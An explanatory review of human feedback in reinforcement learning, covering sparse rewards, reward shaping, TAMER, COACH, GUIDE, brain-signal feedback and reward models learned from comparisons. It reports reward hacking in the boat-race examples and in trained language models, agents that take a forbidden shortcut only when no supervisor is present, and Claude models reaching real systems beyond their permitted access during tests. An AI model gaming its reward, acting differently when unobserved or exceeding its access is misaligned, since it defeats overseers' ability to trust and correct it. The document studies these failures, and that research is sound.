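# Human feedback in reinforcement learning for sparse rewards, misaligned objectives and unsafe exploration: what the evidence shows

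## What goes wrong in reinforcement learning, and what can human judgement add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Each action brings a number, called the reward, and over many attempts the agent learns to choose actions that bring more of it. Researchers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Normally a designer writes the reward in advance, as a formula or code. The reward may then come so rarely that the agent never receives it, or it may encourage behaviour that nobody wanted. A real machine may also do damage while it learns what works. In methods that use human feedback, a person rates, compares, corrects or stops the agent's actions during training.

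### A robot on an island

A toy example introduces the vocabulary. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test worlds on boards of at most ten by ten cells. In one of them, a robot starts on an island and has to reach a goal cell without entering the water, which would break it. The robot's position is the *state*, and its four possible moves (left, right, up, down) are the *actions*. The robot loses 1 point for every move and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An attempt, or *episode*, ends at the goal, in the water or after 100 moves. The robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick a move in each cell.

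The *return* is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the *discount*, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 50 that is 100 moves away counts for about 18 now. With no discount (γ = 1), a robot two moves from the goal that walks straight there receives −1 for the first move and −1 + 50 for the second, a return of 48.

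That 48 is the *value* of the cell under this policy, which is the return the robot can expect from there on. The *advantage* of an action is the return expected after taking it, minus the value of the cell. If the robot steps back before walking to the goal, it needs four moves in all and earns 46, so the step back has an advantage of −2. If it instead steps into water, and water carries no penalty beyond ending the episode, the return is −1 and the advantage is −49. Many algorithms estimate these quantities from experience and shift the policy towards actions with a positive advantage.

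The agent needs data for its estimates, so it must sometimes try actions that look inferior, which is called *exploration*. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common method, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Two of the three problems begin with exploration.

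### When the reward never arrives

Suppose the island were a maze with 20 forks, each with one correct branch out of two. A wrong turn ends the attempt, moves carry no penalty, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts on average. That many attempts would take about twelve days at one per second, and the chance of having reached the goal by then is only about 63%. With ten more forks, the average rises to over a billion attempts. Until the first success, every return is zero, so every estimated advantage is also zero and the policy has no signal to learn from.

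This is the problem of *sparse reward*. The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Zhang and colleagues count among the hardest Atari games because points are so rare. Exploration can be difficult even on small boards. Leike and colleagues needed considerable tuning before their agents collected the visible reward, and they point to random moves as an inefficient way to explore a grid.

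In the maze, a person who marks each turn as right or wrong limits the agent to at most 20 mistakes, provided it remembers the answers. Reporting only whether an attempt reached the goal adds nothing, since the reward already provides that information. Comparing two failed attempts and picking the one that got further helps less than marking every turn, but it still gives the agent a direction.

An older remedy for sparse rewards is *reward shaping*, which rewards the agent for intermediate progress. It works often enough to be popular, but it also commonly leads to the next problem, misaligned objectives.

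### When the reward pays for the wrong thing

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the course. The agent had optimised its reward correctly, because circling earned more points than finishing the course normally could. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented this, but did not test the idea there.

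DeepMind (2020) attributes the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. Shaping avoids this if it is *potential-based*, meaning that the designer gives every position a number, such as closeness to the finish, and rewards the agent by the change in that number. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around any loop then add up to zero, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. In CoastRunners, the boat gained reward every time it hit the targets and lost none for turning round.

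Leike and colleagues reproduced this fault in a small boat-race environment. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per move. Stepping on and off one tile therefore earns a net 1 point every two moves, the same rate as completing laps. The researchers also counted the net number of laps, a measure hidden from the agents. Both algorithms they trained collected the visible reward but moved back and forth instead of circling the track.

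Language models show the same fault. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the boards to text and trained Qwen2.5 models on the visible reward. The 7 and 14 billion parameter models settled into the back-and-forth loop, earning a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. The models had shown no such gap before training. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to poor exploration, since the models never sampled the laps. That can hardly be the full explanation, because a larger reasoning model that completed laps without any training on the task earned only 24 visible points. An agent that had tried both would have found almost no reason in the visible reward to prefer laps, and more trials cannot tell it what the designer wants. Telling another large model, also untrained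 on the task, to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22, still less than half of what the lap-completing model reached.

A person's disapproval does not automatically close the gap either. On another of the boards, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only in the half of episodes in which a supervisor is present, and it can see whether the supervisor is there. The agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away. Applying human judgement to episodes that nobody watches requires some substitute for the person, such as a *reward model*, a network trained to predict what the person would have said.

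### When learning does the harm

On the island board, the visible reward matches what the designers want. Both algorithms solved it, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. An agent without prior knowledge can learn that water is bad only by entering it, losing the episode and adjusting its estimates. One fall is seldom enough, because the estimates change slowly and the agent keeps making random moves. The board gave the agents their distance to the nearest water, but neither algorithm could treat that distance as a limit, so neither used it. The falls were harmless in simulation, but a physical robot would have been lost on the first one.

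Prior knowledge helps a great deal. The large language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested came close to the maximum on the island with no training on it. Among their smaller models, those with up to 7 billion parameters mistook water for the goal, probably because both end the episode. Training reinforced this mistake because every move lost a point, so a robot that drowned after three moves lost far less than one that wandered for 50. Rare success, a badly chosen step penalty and a fatal action together taught the models to drown quickly. One of the training runs at 14 billion parameters escaped this pattern and reached the goal reliably, but the others did not.

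A model with extensive prior knowledge can still misjudge its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analyses four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests rather than training. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfigured connection let them reach those systems. Recklessness and a biased reading of the evidence contributed to the break-ins.

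### What a person can tell an agent

People can guide a reinforcement learning agent in many ways, which differ in the information they provide and in what they require of people. The table lists the six that matter most here.

| Input | What it conveys | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of one piece of behaviour | How good it was, in absolute terms | Little time, but the scale must stay steady from one rating to the next |
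| Comparison of two pieces | Which was better, not by how much or why | Watching or reading both |
| Step label | Which particular action was right or wrong | Tedious on long tasks |
| Veto or emergency stop | That an action was unacceptable, not what to do instead | Constant attention and quick reactions |
| Takeover | That the agent was going wrong, and what to do from there | Constant attention, plus skill at the task |
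| Demonstration | A complete way of doing the task | Skill, time and sometimes physical effort |

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe the trade-off behind these rows in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Feedback on a whole episode is easy to give but hard to learn from, because the agent cannot tell which action earned it (the *credit assignment* problem). Feedback on single steps is harder to give but easier to learn from. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but the learner struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging behaviour takes less skill than demonstrating it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach, who can improve an athlete's performance without being able to match it.

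The studies that measure the effort of giving feedback are scattered and mostly small. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared workload scores from 12 people who answered comparison queries about a robot arm with those from another 12 who had corrected an arm by hand. Comparisons have a reputation for being easy to give, and their physical demand was far lower, at 3.8 against 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 against 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small, and with physical effort left out the two groups' scores were nearly equal.

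The other difficulty is the amount of feedback needed. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots, full coverage of one situation needed 153 comparisons of video clips. Participants completed about 41 in half an hour, at about 44 seconds each, and suffered severe fatigue. Long texts take longer to compare. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for choosing between two language-model answers to a difficult question. Marking the good and bad passages as well raised this to only 455 seconds and produced about ten training pairs instead of one. Most of the time went into reading, so it made sense to ask for more feedback once people had read the answers.

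Ratings seem to take less effort. The eight participants in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) generally did not find it hard to rate short stretches of simulated movement. But a thumbs-up carries little information, and its timing matters. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates beside a virtual robot and judge whether it kept enough distance. Participants who were prompted gave more ratings than those who chose when to rate (about 9 against 5), with no detectable extra effort. However, 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the self-timed ones, and the self-timed ratings much more closely tracked how safe people said they had felt. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have made those ratings more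 favourable, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is still plausible that people speak up when something alarms them, which matters for any method that collects ratings on a schedule.

Many readers will know human feedback from chatbots, which made the abbreviation RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) common. In a chatbot, the language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the starting state, and people usually compare two finished answers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes such pairwise comparison as a very limited way of giving feedback, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat language models as one application beside games and robotics. Success with chatbots is mainly evidence about misspecified objectives. It offers little evidence about whether feedback can help a robot find a rare reward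 or stay out of the water while it learns.

### Measuring success

Each problem needs its own measure. For sparse rewards, it is the success rate, the share of attempts that reach the goal, together with the number of steps the agent needs before it succeeds. For a misspecified objective, it is the gap between the reward the agent trains on, whether a designer wrote it or a model learned it from people, and the *true reward*, which measures what the designers wanted. An experimenter can compute that gap in a game or on a board, but elsewhere, as Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the true reward exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. For unsafe exploration, it is the number of harmful acts over the whole of training, because a test of the finished agent misses the harm it did while learning.

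Doing well on one measure does not mean an agent will do well on another. The island agents reached the goal reliably but failed on the measure of harm, while the boat-race agents collected plenty of reward without making progress. A robot that never moves has a perfect safety record but never completes its task. Combining the measures into a single score does not solve the problem, because on the boards of Leike and colleagues, an agent that does nothing can score below one that reaches the goal unsafely.

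## How does an agent learn from praise and criticism while it acts?

The most obvious way to use a person's ratings is to treat them as reward. The learning algorithm stays the same, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns the most praise over time. But people who praise a step usually mean only that the step was right. They do not check whether the agent could go back and earn the same praise again.

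### Praise that pays for going back and forth

Suppose an agent stands two steps from a goal, where the episode ends. A person gives +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back, and the discount γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal earns

1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Stepping forward and back for ever earns

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9² − 0.5 × 0.9³ + … = (1 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.55 / 0.19 = 2.89

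An agent that maximises praise therefore never reaches the goal. Even when it is one step away, turning back and starting the loop is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 2.89 = 2.11, while the last step is worth only 1.

Harsher criticism would solve this problem. The agent stops gaining from the loop once the penalty for a step back exceeds 0.71, or once the bonus for arrival exceeds about 1.1. But these thresholds depend on a discount that the trainer never sees. Trainers who mostly praise, like the prompted participants in Coroiu and colleagues' crate-sorting experiment, are especially likely to miss them. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that earlier research often ran into such loops when agents treated human feedback as reward.

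### Shaping without loops

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, removes such loops. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the extra reward for moving from there to the next state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the example is minus the number of steps left, it is −2 at the start, −1 in the next cell and 0 at the goal. The first step forward now earns an extra reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, a step back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8, and the last step earns 1. Walking to the goal earns a discounted total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. Going back and forth for ever earns (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.19, which is also 2. The extra reward no longer favours either, so the better choice depends only on the task's own reward.

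Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this result requires when episodes end. Over an episode of N steps, every potential along the way enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. Only the two ends remain:

return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where it ends up. Grześ gives an example with two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, they are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward for any discount factor γ above about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit, fixes this.

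A person giving live feedback can hardly meet these conditions, because they would have to keep a fixed number in mind for every state and rate each move by the exact discounted difference. Potential-based shaping may help an agent find a rare reward sooner, but it cannot correct a reward for the wrong behaviour, because it is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the task has no reward of its own, this kind of shaping gives the agent no basis for preferring one behaviour to another.

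An agent can also treat praise and criticism as information about its policy instead of as reward. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) reports that researchers first used people's criticism as reward and later found this alternative more efficient. Three influential methods take this approach, and they differ in how they interpret a rating.

### TAMER: predict the rating and act on it

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, observe that an attentive trainer already considers an action's consequences when judging it, so the agent does not need to add up future ratings. In their method, TAMER, the agent learns to predict the rating the person would give each action and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. In the loop example, it predicts +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back, so it walks to the goal.

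To make a prediction, the agent describes the state and the action by a list of numbers f, called features, and computes a weighted sum of them, w·f. When the person gives a rating h, it corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

w ← w + α(h − w·f)f

The step size α sets how far one rating moves the weights. If the trainer gives no rating, the weights don't change, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away.

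Ratings also arrive late. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge one action before the next begins. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over several recent actions. It replaces f in the update with Σcₜfₜ, where the credit cₜ is the probability that the person meant step t. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that people react after 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, with all delays in that range equally likely. A rating that arrives just as a step ends then gives that step no credit, the step before it 25%, and the two steps before that 37.5% each.

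The agent makes no random moves. If the trainer keeps criticizing an action, the action's predicted rating eventually falls below another's, and the agent tries that other action instead. This leaves exploration to the trainer, so the agent may never discover a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

Human feedback gave agents an early advantage in Tetris and Mountain Car, but it also limited how well they eventually played Tetris. After two practice runs, nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the published learning programs that Knox and Stone listed for comparison had cleared five at most by that stage. With far more practice, the best of those programs went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think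 they could improve the agent's play any further. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, TAMER agents were ahead of a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five of 20 episodes and about level with it afterwards. The agents of the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than that algorithm.

### Deep TAMER and fifteen minutes of bowling

A weighted sum of hand-chosen features is too simple for an agent that sees only the pixels of a screen. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network, Ĥ, and trained the network to reduce the error

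c[Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

for each recent action separately, where c is again the probability that the person meant that action. The agent also stored every rating and learned from it repeatedly. That matters because a trainer gave only about 1,000 ratings in a session. To save more of the trainer's time, the researchers taught the part of the network that processes images beforehand, on screens from random play.

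They tested the method on the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each played two games themselves, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score had passed their trainers' average, and by the end it had passed a professional game tester's score. Six of the nine agents outplayed their own trainers. Conventional deep reinforcement learning had reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even with days of training. The original TAMER, which nine people also tried on the same screens, learned nothing useful.

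This is good evidence that people can teach a skill they do not have, as the coach in the previous section does. But it comes from one game, Bowling, which suits this kind of training because it has only ten frames and the trainer sees the result of each ball within seconds. The timing of credit also mattered. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues spread credit evenly over about the last four seconds, so more than half of it went to actions two to four seconds old. When eight people trained agents with a credit curve that favoured the last second, the agents learned less well. That curve gave only about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, so the throw itself went almost unrewarded.

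### Policy shaping: feedback as evidence

TAMER takes the size of a rating seriously. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treat feedback as evidence about which action is right. Suppose that a person's verdict on an action is correct with probability C, and that the action was as likely to be right as wrong before any feedback. If approvals outnumber disapprovals by Δ, Bayes' rule gives

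P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If a person is right 80% of the time, one approval makes the probability that an action is right 80%. Two more approvals than disapprovals make it 94%, and three more make it 98.5%. An approval and a disapproval cancel out. If the person is right only half the time, as they would be by guessing, the formula returns 50% however much feedback they give. An agent that also learns from the task's reward can combine these probabilities with its own estimates. Because it doesn't treat praise as a reward to collect, it cannot get stuck in a loop of repeating actions to earn more praise.

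The arithmetic relies on each verdict being independent, but a trainer who misunderstands the task will repeat the same mistake. With C at 0.8, five mistaken approvals of the same action leave the agent 99.9% sure that a wrong action is right.

### The same step, praised and scolded

TAMER and policy shaping both assume that a person's opinion of an action does not depend on what the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants first saw examples of a bad dog that walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog that took a detour, and a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. They then rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

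The dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. In the first two episodes it was bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and in the third the dog always took the detour. The table shows how people rated the first step of the third episode, which was identical for everyone. The second column gives that step's advantage over the dog's usual behaviour.

| Earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Mean rating | Median rating |
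|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Positive | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | Zero | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | Negative | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. Ratings after bad behaviour differed clearly from those in the other two groups, but the difference between those two groups (−18.3 and −10.8) could be due to chance.

A method designed for fixed ratings has no good way to handle ratings that change. If it receives both +9.8 and −10.8 for the same action in the same state, a model that weights them equally predicts about −0.5, which matches neither rating. Policy shaping treats praise for a half-good action as permanent evidence that the action is right, and the trainer must give an equal amount of criticism to cancel it. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards, so they chose an update that keeps adjusting to new ratings. This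 helps with slow changes but causes a problem when a trainer gradually gives less praise for something the agent has already learned.

Suppose a TAMER agent predicts a rating of 4 for staying put and 3 for moving forward, and it correctly stays. The trainer, who now expects this, gives a mild +1. With a step size of 0.5, the prediction for staying drops to 2.5, so the agent moves forward next time even though it was praised for staying. MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying beside a ball. When they later gave it a single reward for doing so again, it drove away.

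### COACH: feedback as advantage

If people rate an action by comparing it with what the agent usually does, the agent can use the rating in place of the advantage. This is the idea behind COACH, the method that MacGlashan and colleagues built on their experiment. It does not estimate advantages from reward but updates the policy directly with the person's feedback f:

θ ← θ + αf ∇ ln π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it the other way. Even faint praise makes an action more likely, because the update does not treat f as a target to match. Silence leaves the policy unchanged, which is correct once the agent always takes an action, because the action's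 advantage has then shrunk to zero. If the feedback equals the advantage, the updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve, though a very different policy may still be better.

The dog experiment only partly supports this reading. The reading explains the switch from praise to criticism, but repeating the usual detour has an advantage of zero, and people still scolded the dog for it. They had seen the shorter route in the examples, so they may have compared the dog with the best behaviour they knew as well as with its own past behaviour.

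On a real robot, COACH also has to deal with delay. The version for the TurtleBot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, applies feedback to the action of six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds ago. It also keeps a fading record of earlier actions, known as an eligibility trace:

e ← λe + ∇ ln π(a|s) for the action of six steps earlier, then θ ← θ + αfe

The decay λ determines how far back the feedback reaches. For the ordinary +1 and −1 buttons it was 0.95, which halves an action's share of the feedback in under half a second. For a +4 button it was 0.9999, which takes almost four minutes to halve the share and so covers a whole lesson. Using a technique borrowed from animal training, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, then led it to a cylinder with the ball and pressed +4. The robot later found the cylinder without the ball.

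The robot learned five behaviours this way, each in less than two minutes. With TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm would respond to each button, so the results are weak evidence of how well an untrained person could train the robot. The comparison was also based only on whether each behaviour worked, with no scores.

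*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH also has a theoretical weakness. It ignores the discount factor γ, which matters if the trainer gives feedback other than advantages. In the paper's example, going left brings 4 points and then 10 more, while going right brings 10 at once. Right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH goes left regardless if the trainer reports the points for each step. Multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ fixes this. TAMER also does badly with this kind of feedback, because it looks only one step ahead. Shah and colleagues tested the corrected version of COACH on a small grid, with computer-generated feedback instead of human trainers. It worked with step-by-step points, right-or-wrong labels and advantages.

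### Fifty untrained trainers

Most of these results come from a few trainers, sometimes the researchers themselves. For *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithms. Each person rated an agent continuously for ten minutes by hovering a mouse over a scale, and the agent's reward was the sum of this rating and the game's sparse reward. Meanwhile, a network learned to predict the person's ratings, and it supplied the feedback for ten more minutes of training after the person had left.

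In two maze games (a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek), agents trained with GUIDE had success rates up to 30 percentage points higher than agents trained with the same algorithm and no feedback. They also reached the level of ordinary reinforcement learning in half the time. Part of the gain seems to have come from exploration, since the GUIDE agents uncovered the treasure hunt map faster early in training, though the others later caught up. The researchers' adaptation of Deep TAMER to these games trailed GUIDE by up to 40 points on average across all 50 trainers.

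GUIDE treats praise as reward, the practice that causes the problem in the loop example. The mazes' scoring probably prevented that problem. Each step subtracts 1 point and a rating adds at most 1, so the agent can't gain points by wandering in circles, however much praise it gets, while the treasure adds 10. A task without a step penalty would lack this safeguard.

In Bowling, feedback made little difference. This version of the game required one decision per ball (where to start, and when and which way to steer) instead of about 20 a second, and the ordinary algorithm did nearly as well as GUIDE. Much of the trainers' contribution in Deep TAMER may therefore have been linking a good score to the right moment among hundreds of frames, but the two studies used different learning algorithms, so we can't confirm this by comparing them.

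Zhang, Ji and colleagues corrected for trainers' delay by shifting all ratings by a fixed amount. They tried the tasks themselves, then chose two seconds for Bowling and one second for the mazes. These shifts are five to ten times the delay COACH used on the TurtleBot. A person can react almost at once to a robot turning the wrong way, but has to watch a bowling ball roll before judging the throw. The shift therefore has to be set for each task, and a fixed value will be wrong for some trainers.

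The same 50 people's ratings also show how unstable live feedback is. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) found that the same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical stretches of play at least 100 time steps apart. The dog experiment would predict this, but fatigue and wandering attention would produce much the same pattern. Ji and Chen therefore compared only ratings given within the same five seconds, rather than across a whole session. They treated small differences as ties and trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. People can also give such comparisons directly.

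For the 15 people with the best scores on tests of reaction time and spatial reasoning, this produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games. Across all 50, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. Training a separate model for each person and letting the 50 models vote on which of two stretches was better worked for the whole group. In the two mazes, agents trained on the votes even outperformed agents with a detailed reward written by experts. Inconsistency between people seems to matter at least as much here as one person's changing standards, and pooling many trainers' judgments deals with it better than any correction to a single trainer's ratings. But pooling isn't possible for a household robot that learns from only one owner.

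### Reading feedback from the brain

Constant rating is tiring, so several groups have tried to read the trainer's judgement from brain activity. When people see a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic electrical response, the *error-related potential*, which electrodes on the scalp can detect (electroencephalography, or EEG). In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) trained a network to use EEG recordings to estimate the probability p that a person had seen an error. A simulated robot arm then received 1 − p as extra reward while it learned to move a can past obstacles.

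With recordings from 12 people, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts in the last third of training. In the same period, it never succeeded with sparse reward alone and succeeded in 54% of attempts with a detailed hand-written reward. The network recognised errors with roughly 70 to 90% accuracy for most people, so the agent could evidently learn from quite noisy feedback.

However, none of the 12 saw this arm. Kim replayed recordings of their brain activity from an older experiment in which they had watched a different robot. Such recordings can carry information about the arm's movements only if a program matches them to those movements. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn from a signal as noisy as decoded brain activity. It is still unknown whether a person watching the arm would produce a useful signal at the right moments.

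It is also unclear how heavily to weight such feedback. In Kim's experiment, the arm did best with the heaviest of three weights on the brain signal. But on a similar task, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that success rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. Results varied so much between runs that these differences are hard to trust, and the number of collisions did not fall steadily.

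Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen in the brain. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) takes a first step by linking these signals to how well an agent performs, and *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) trains agents from a limited set of recordings. Blood flow takes several seconds to respond, so an agent learning from it live would have to work out which of its recent actions the person had reacted to.

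## How is a reward function learned from human comparisons, and how accurate is it?

A person can rate an agent live for fifteen minutes of bowling, but many agents need thousands of hours of practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people about less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, trained a reward model on the answers, and used it to rate the rest. People watched two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better one, because the researchers found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

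### Acting, comparing and refitting

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts in its game or simulator, the reward model scores each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise those scores. In the second, a program sends a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour. The person answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell". The third process keeps refitting the reward model to the answers and passes each new version to the agent.

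The agent starts out moving at random, so the first clips show little good behaviour. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons came from this stage. Comparisons were then requested less often, but the requests never stopped, so that the reward model could be trained on new behaviour as the agent changed.

Christiano and colleagues also had to hide clues about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped telling the agent when an episode ended. A robot whose episode ends whenever it falls over can learn from the ending that falling matters, without any human feedback.

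### From choices to rewards

To learn from choices, the reward model needs a rule that connects them to rewards. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. The reward model assigns a number to every step, and R is the sum of these numbers over a clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

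If the two clips have summed rewards of 3 and 2, this gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.731. Equal sums give 0.5, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Training looks for rewards that make the person's actual answers likely. It does so by reducing the loss

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)]

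The sum runs over all the pairs that people have judged. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, the values swap, and for a tie both are ½. If the rewards sum to 3 for clip 1 and 2 for clip 2, choosing clip 1 adds 0.313 to the loss and choosing clip 2 adds 1.313. Each training step raises the rewards in the chosen clip and lowers them in the other, while a tie moves the two sums closer together. In this example, the gradient on the sums is about 2.7 times as large for a choice of clip 2, the less expected choice, as for a choice of clip 1.

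People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, split evenly between the two clips. The probability P becomes 0.9P + 0.05, which turns 0.731 into 0.708. This correction matters most when the clips' reward sums are far apart. If the sums are 10 and 0 and the person picks the worse clip, the loss is 10 without the correction and 3 with it, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the rewards.

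### What comparisons leave open

A comparison records which clip was better, but not by how much. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) give the example of a clip worth 10 points, which gets the same label whether it loses to a clip worth 11 or one worth 100. The model can learn how large the difference is only if it is also trained on comparisons with clips in between. This limitation was one reason their agents in the submarine game Seaquest kept shooting enemies and never learned to bring divers to the surface, which earns far more points.

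The predicted probability depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling the sums from 3 and 2 to 6 and 4 raises it from 0.731 to 0.881. But the scale only reflects how consistently the person chooses. If someone picks the better clip every time, the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow, so no finite scale fits best. Adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the probability if the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before the agent used them.

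A comparison also doesn't show which step earned the reward. If a two-step clip has a total reward of 3, the steps could be worth 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5, and the formula would predict the same choice in each case. Comparisons of clips that combine the same steps with different ones narrow this down, but a few hundred answers are seldom enough to settle it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for large rewards and for jumps from one step to the next. In the example, the penalty is 13.5 for rewards of 3 and 0 but only 2.25 for 1.5 and 1.5, so the model spreads the reward evenly unless other answers contradict this. The even split is a guess about what people meant, but it gives the agent a steadier signal.

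### What 700 answers taught

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The agents never saw the true reward, which was used only to measure their success. Judges compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds. Most judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, about a tenth of the time people needed for the assistive-robot clips described earlier. An experiment took 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 answers cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

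With 700 labels, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all the robot tasks, though their progress was less steady. With 1,400 labels from a simulated judge (a program that picks whichever clip earned more true reward), they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

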